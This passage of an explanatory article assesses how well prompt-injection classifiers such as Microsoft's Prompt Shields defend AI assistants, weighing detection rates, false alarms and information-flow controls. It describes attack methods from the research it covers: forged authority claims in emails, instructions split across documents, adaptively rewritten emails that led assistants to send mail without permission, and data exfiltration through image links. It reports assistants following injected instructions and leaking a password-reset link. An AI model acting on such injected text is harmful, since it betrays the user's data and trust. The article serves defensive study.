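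*MoJE* (Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison by IBM researchers, shows the same pattern but is now only of historical interest. It tested the 2023 preview of Jailbreak Risk Detection, the forerunner of Prompt Shields. The preview had a recall of 44 percent and a precision of 99.5 percent. About a fifth of the paper's jailbreak collection were plainly harmful questions rather than jailbreaks.

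### Checking the classifier on real traffic

A developer who doubts all these test sets could follow Microsoft's advice and measure the errors on real requests. Someone would then have to read the inputs and decide which were attacks. *CorrectGuard*, an October 2026 paper by the Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, explains why this is often impossible. Privacy policies and contracts may forbid staff to read what customers send, and some rules also forbid showing the text to other AI models. The operator of Bob's assistant could then see that the classifier had passed Eve's email, but nobody would be allowed to open the email and discover the mistake.

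The researchers tried to estimate such mistakes with a second model, which receives the input and the guardrail's decision and predicts whether the decision was right. They trained or prompted it with public, labelled examples, then tested it on a dataset it had not seen. They repeated this for each of 13 datasets, including the attacks from LLMail-Inject.

The test did not include Prompt Shields. It used three guardrails with openly available weights as stand-ins: IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Granite Guardian's decisions were right 58 percent of the time on average. GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten examples, was correct 84 percent of the time when judging whether those decisions were right. For the other two guardrails, the best method's gains over simply trusting the guardrail were smaller, at 11 and 14 points, and varied widely between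 datasets. With Qwen3Guard, that method helped on only six of the 13.

Those results require a model that can read the text. To meet stricter privacy rules, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each input with a coded fingerprint designed to keep anyone from reconstructing the original. The estimates then improved on blind trust by at most three points, and for Qwen3Guard they were slightly worse than blind trust.

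## Can a classifier be relied on to stop prompt attacks?

A classifier can reduce the number of prompt attacks that succeed, but nobody has shown that one can stop them all, and Microsoft doesn't claim that Prompt Shields does. Researchers have raised four main doubts about relying on one. The text alone may not show whether it is an attack, detectors do worse on unfamiliar attacks, false alarms can far outnumber real ones, and a general language model might detect attacks better.

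### When the text is not enough

Suppose Bob's assistant also handles travel claims, and an email asks for a refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant should process the refund if that is true, but if it is false, the same email is attempted fraud. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use a case like this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to argue that prompt injection often relies on false context rather than on instructions hidden in data. They apply Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, to an assistant's actions. The theory judges a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject and content, and by the terms on which the information is shared.

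One study tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed that a policy or an earlier agreement had authorised the assistant to act. In the other, it was an ordinary request or remark. The study ran two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on the emails alone and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen email of the first kind a higher score than one of the second. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The two versions of Prompt Guard got 0.43 and 0.59.

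That result is less damaging than it looks, because the two clauses use different words and a detector trained on such pairs could probably learn to tell them apart. But it could not determine from the email whether the claim of authority was true, and an honest colleague might write exactly the same clause.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove this point using two situations in which the assistant has identical information, one where the action is appropriate and one where an attacker has invented the context. Any rule must treat the two alike, so if the assistant acts with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *p* and the honest request fails with probability 1 − *p*. A rule that stops nine in ten of these attacks also stops nine in ten of the matching honest requests. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that receives identical text in both cases. The proof does not show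 how often such cases arise, which depends on what the system can check. A cryptographic signature, a company record or a question to the user can each settle some claims, but not all.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests of assistants suggest that giving a detector more context helps, though unevenly. After a few legitimate requests showed what the user's permission covered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7.0 percent of requests that went beyond it, down from 29.9 percent, while GPT-5.4's rate fell only from 36.2 to 24.5 percent. TaskTracker, which takes the user's task into account, clearly outperformed Prompt Shields in the LLMail-Inject contest. Prompt Shields can receive the user's prompt along with the documents, but Microsoft has not explained whether the prompt affects how it classifies a document.

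More context also gives attackers more opportunities. Someone who can influence the early exchanges may be able to mislead the assistant about what the user allows. An attacker can also split the instructions across several documents, and a check that judged each document separately might find nothing wrong. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, notes that catching such attacks may require linking sources and keeping track of earlier interactions.

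### Unfamiliar data and adaptive attackers

Even when the text contains enough evidence, a detector may fail to recognise it in a new form. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open models. Every AUROC was above 0.99 in the usual test, which holds back some examples from each dataset. The scores fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points in a stricter test, which uses a whole dataset left out of training.

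One likely reason is that a classifier can learn the style of a dataset instead of the signs of an attack. If every example from one source is malicious, the classifier can get the right answer just by recognising the source. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time. But removing the features that seemed most tied to particular datasets hardly changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

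The problem affects false alarms too. The classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of held-back Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4 percent when it had trained on none. Fomin did not test Prompt Shields, which flagged no Enron emails in Microsoft's own test. But the Enron archive is widely used and could be in Prompt Shields' training data, which would make that result weaker evidence of how it handles other email.

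Microsoft keeps updating the classifier to handle new attacks. Fomin's results partly support this approach, since the same classifiers did very well on a dataset once they had trained on part of it. Retraining should therefore help against further attacks of a known kind, but it can't protect the first victims. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better, which changed overall accuracy by anywhere from −1.75 to +0.7 points.

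Detection is harder against an adaptive attacker, who deliberately makes new inputs difficult to classify. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of six detection systems including Azure's, found that attacks could evade detection and still work, with evasion rates of up to 100 percent.

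Automation makes such persistence easy. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three parallel runs. The assistant sent an email without permission in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the unrevised emails. The best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 percent of cases. The experiment tested the assistant's judgement, not a separate detector, but it indicates that a low success rate for fixed attacks may be a poor guide to how well a defence resists attacks that adapt.

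The other reply is to combine defences, which helped in LLMail-Inject. The gain is limited, however, because detectors tend to miss the same attacks. Prompt Shields and the Phi-4 version of TaskTracker together caught 92.4 percent of the first-phase attacks, but would have caught at least 95 percent if their mistakes had been independent. An attacker who knows both defences will look for attacks that both miss.

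### When attacks are rare

Because most of what an assistant reads is harmless, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when nobody is trying to evade it. Suppose a company's assistant handles one million documents, of which 100 contain an attack, and its detector has a recall of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The detector flags 60 attacks and misses 40. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents, so only about one alarm in 168 is real. At one minute per alarm, one person would need more than four working weeks to review them all.

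Better recall would barely change this. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of only 1 percent. Lowering the false positive rate does far more:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real, at 60% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 37.5% |

It is hard to say which row describes Prompt Shields. Raising no false alarms on 1,000 Enron emails is a good result, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing so. At that rate, the company would get about 3,000 false alarms. Telling the lower rates apart would require testing on tens of thousands of harmless documents that resemble the company's own.

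*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should judge detectors at the low false positive rates that real traffic requires. The paper sets each detector's score threshold to match an acceptable false positive rate, then measures how many attacks the detector still catches. This can change how detectors rank. Prompt Guard had a better AUROC than another detector, InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at a false positive rate of 1 percent it caught 12.8 percent of attacks and InjecGuard caught 20.4 percent.

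At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the researchers' own detector caught 65.3 percent of attacks and Prompt Guard caught 9.4 percent. These figures are somewhat too high for all the detectors, because the researchers set the thresholds using the test data, which they acknowledge they should not have done. Many of the attacks also came from templates. Even so, in the company's case, a detector as accurate as the researchers' would raise about 15 false alarms for every attack it caught. Prompt Shields customers cannot adjust the threshold themselves because they get no score.

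The harm from a false alarm depends on how the application responds. If it blocks every flagged document, almost 10,000 harmless ones go unread in the example with a 1 percent rate, and users will probably ask for the check to be switched off. Annotating avoids that, but it lets the 60 detected attacks through unless the application acts on the warning. The application could instead let the assistant summarise a flagged email but remove its mailbox search and web access for that request. Bob would still get his summary, and Eve would not get the password link. This works better with the separate API than with Foundry's annotations, which may arrive too late. The 40 attacks that the classifier missed would still reach an assistant with all its tools.

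### Would a general model do better?

The best detector Jacob and colleagues trained was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which did much better than smaller models with the same training. Larger models seem to help, which raises the question of whether developers need a specialised classifier.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised systems with general models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful. General models took the top six places in the paper's benchmark, BELLS. GPT-4 caught about 87 percent of harmful requests, whether plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless ones. But some of the specialised systems are built to find jailbreaks, and they lost many points on harmful questions that contained no jailbreak. BELLS therefore measures a broader skill than detecting jailbreaks and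 prompt injection, which is what Prompt Shields is sold for.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, tested 33 systems for speed and cost as well as accuracy, with more mixed results. On jailbreaks, the general models had the higher median detection rate in three of four datasets. They also flagged a median of 14.2 percent of harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak, compared with 50.4 percent for the dedicated detectors. It is debatable whether those flags are mistakes, because *BELLS-O* counts a harmless question in a jailbreak's wording as harmless, whereas Microsoft's categories describe the wording itself. Prompt Shields might therefore be doing its job by flagging such a question.

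Two dedicated detectors beat the general models on prompt injection. One of them, PIGuard, caught 92.1 percent of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, while no general model caught more than 69.2 percent. Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models about harm, not injection, and they note that a better-suited question might narrow the gap. The LLMail-Inject results support that, because the LLM judge there was used to detect injections and caught far more than Prompt Shields did. The performance of such judges depends heavily on how their instructions are worded. Fomin tested one small Llama model with four sets of instructions, and its detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11 to 93 percent, while its false positive rate rose from 1.4 to 18.9 percent.

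General models also cost more and take longer. Across the attack tests in BELLS-O, PIGuard took 0.21 seconds per prompt and cost about 7 cents per thousand prompts, while GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds and cost $1.05. PIGuard ran on a rented processor, so its time excludes any network delay. Checking a million short documents with GPT-5.2 would cost about $1,050. Many companies could afford that, but the delay may matter more. An agent that makes 20 tool calls in a row would spend 25 seconds waiting for GPT-5.2's checks and about four seconds waiting for PIGuard's.

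A developer could run a fast classifier on everything and have a general model review what it flags. Reviewing the 10,059 alarms in the earlier example would cost around $11 and could remove many of the false ones. The review would not catch the 40 missed attacks, because the general model would never receive them.

Neither benchmark reports a result for Prompt Shields. The Azure product in BELLS-O is the filter for harmful content. CeSIA's *BELLS-O* documentation page lists Prompt Shields among the systems the benchmark's software can test, so outsiders could run the comparison.

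### Limiting the harm

Microsoft argues that the classifier does not have to catch everything. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as Prompt Shields, from deterministic ones, which guarantee by design that a particular attack cannot succeed. It considers deterministic detection of injections an unsolved research problem. It therefore assumes that some injections will get past Prompt Shields and Spotlighting, and tries to design its products so that these do no damage. Programmers have long treated memory errors similarly, adding protections that make even undiscovered bugs harder to exploit.

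Three kinds of protection could help against Eve's attack. Access controls limit what the assistant can read, for example by keeping Copilot from summarising files that carry a certain label. If Bob's assistant could not open password-reset messages, Eve could not use it to steal them. Microsoft also blocks known routes for leaking data. After the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injected instruction could make an assistant display an image whose web address contained private data, Microsoft blocked that technique and then others, including certain untrusted links. Microsoft also requires the user's approval for actions that remain risky. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft concedes that such confirmations make a product less convenient.

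None of these depends on recognising Eve's wording, which is their great advantage over a classifier. But each covers only the data, route or action it was built for, and security researchers have kept finding gaps in Copilot. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes a flaw, since fixed, that exposed private data without any action by the user. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that two fixes had failed to close another. In December, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) described three more, all patched by mid-November and with no known use by criminals, and noted that a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) says these three bypassed Microsoft's prompt-injection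 defences, a term that covers much more than the classifier.

Microsoft's researchers are also working on a more general guarantee. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a system that applies an established computer security technique to agents. It labels data by how secret or trustworthy it is, carries those labels over to anything derived from that data, and refuses actions that the labels forbid. Eve's email would be labelled untrusted and Bob's reset link secret. A rule could then stop any request influenced by untrusted text from sending secret data to an outside address, however Eve worded her email. Microsoft presents FIDES as a foundation for its next generation of defences, not as part of Prompt Shields.

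The guarantee depends on the quality of the labels and rules, and strict rules interfere with legitimate work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that a system that blocks all influence from outside text would also ignore a genuine approval from the department head. This would protect Bob from forged approvals, but he would have to process the real ones himself.
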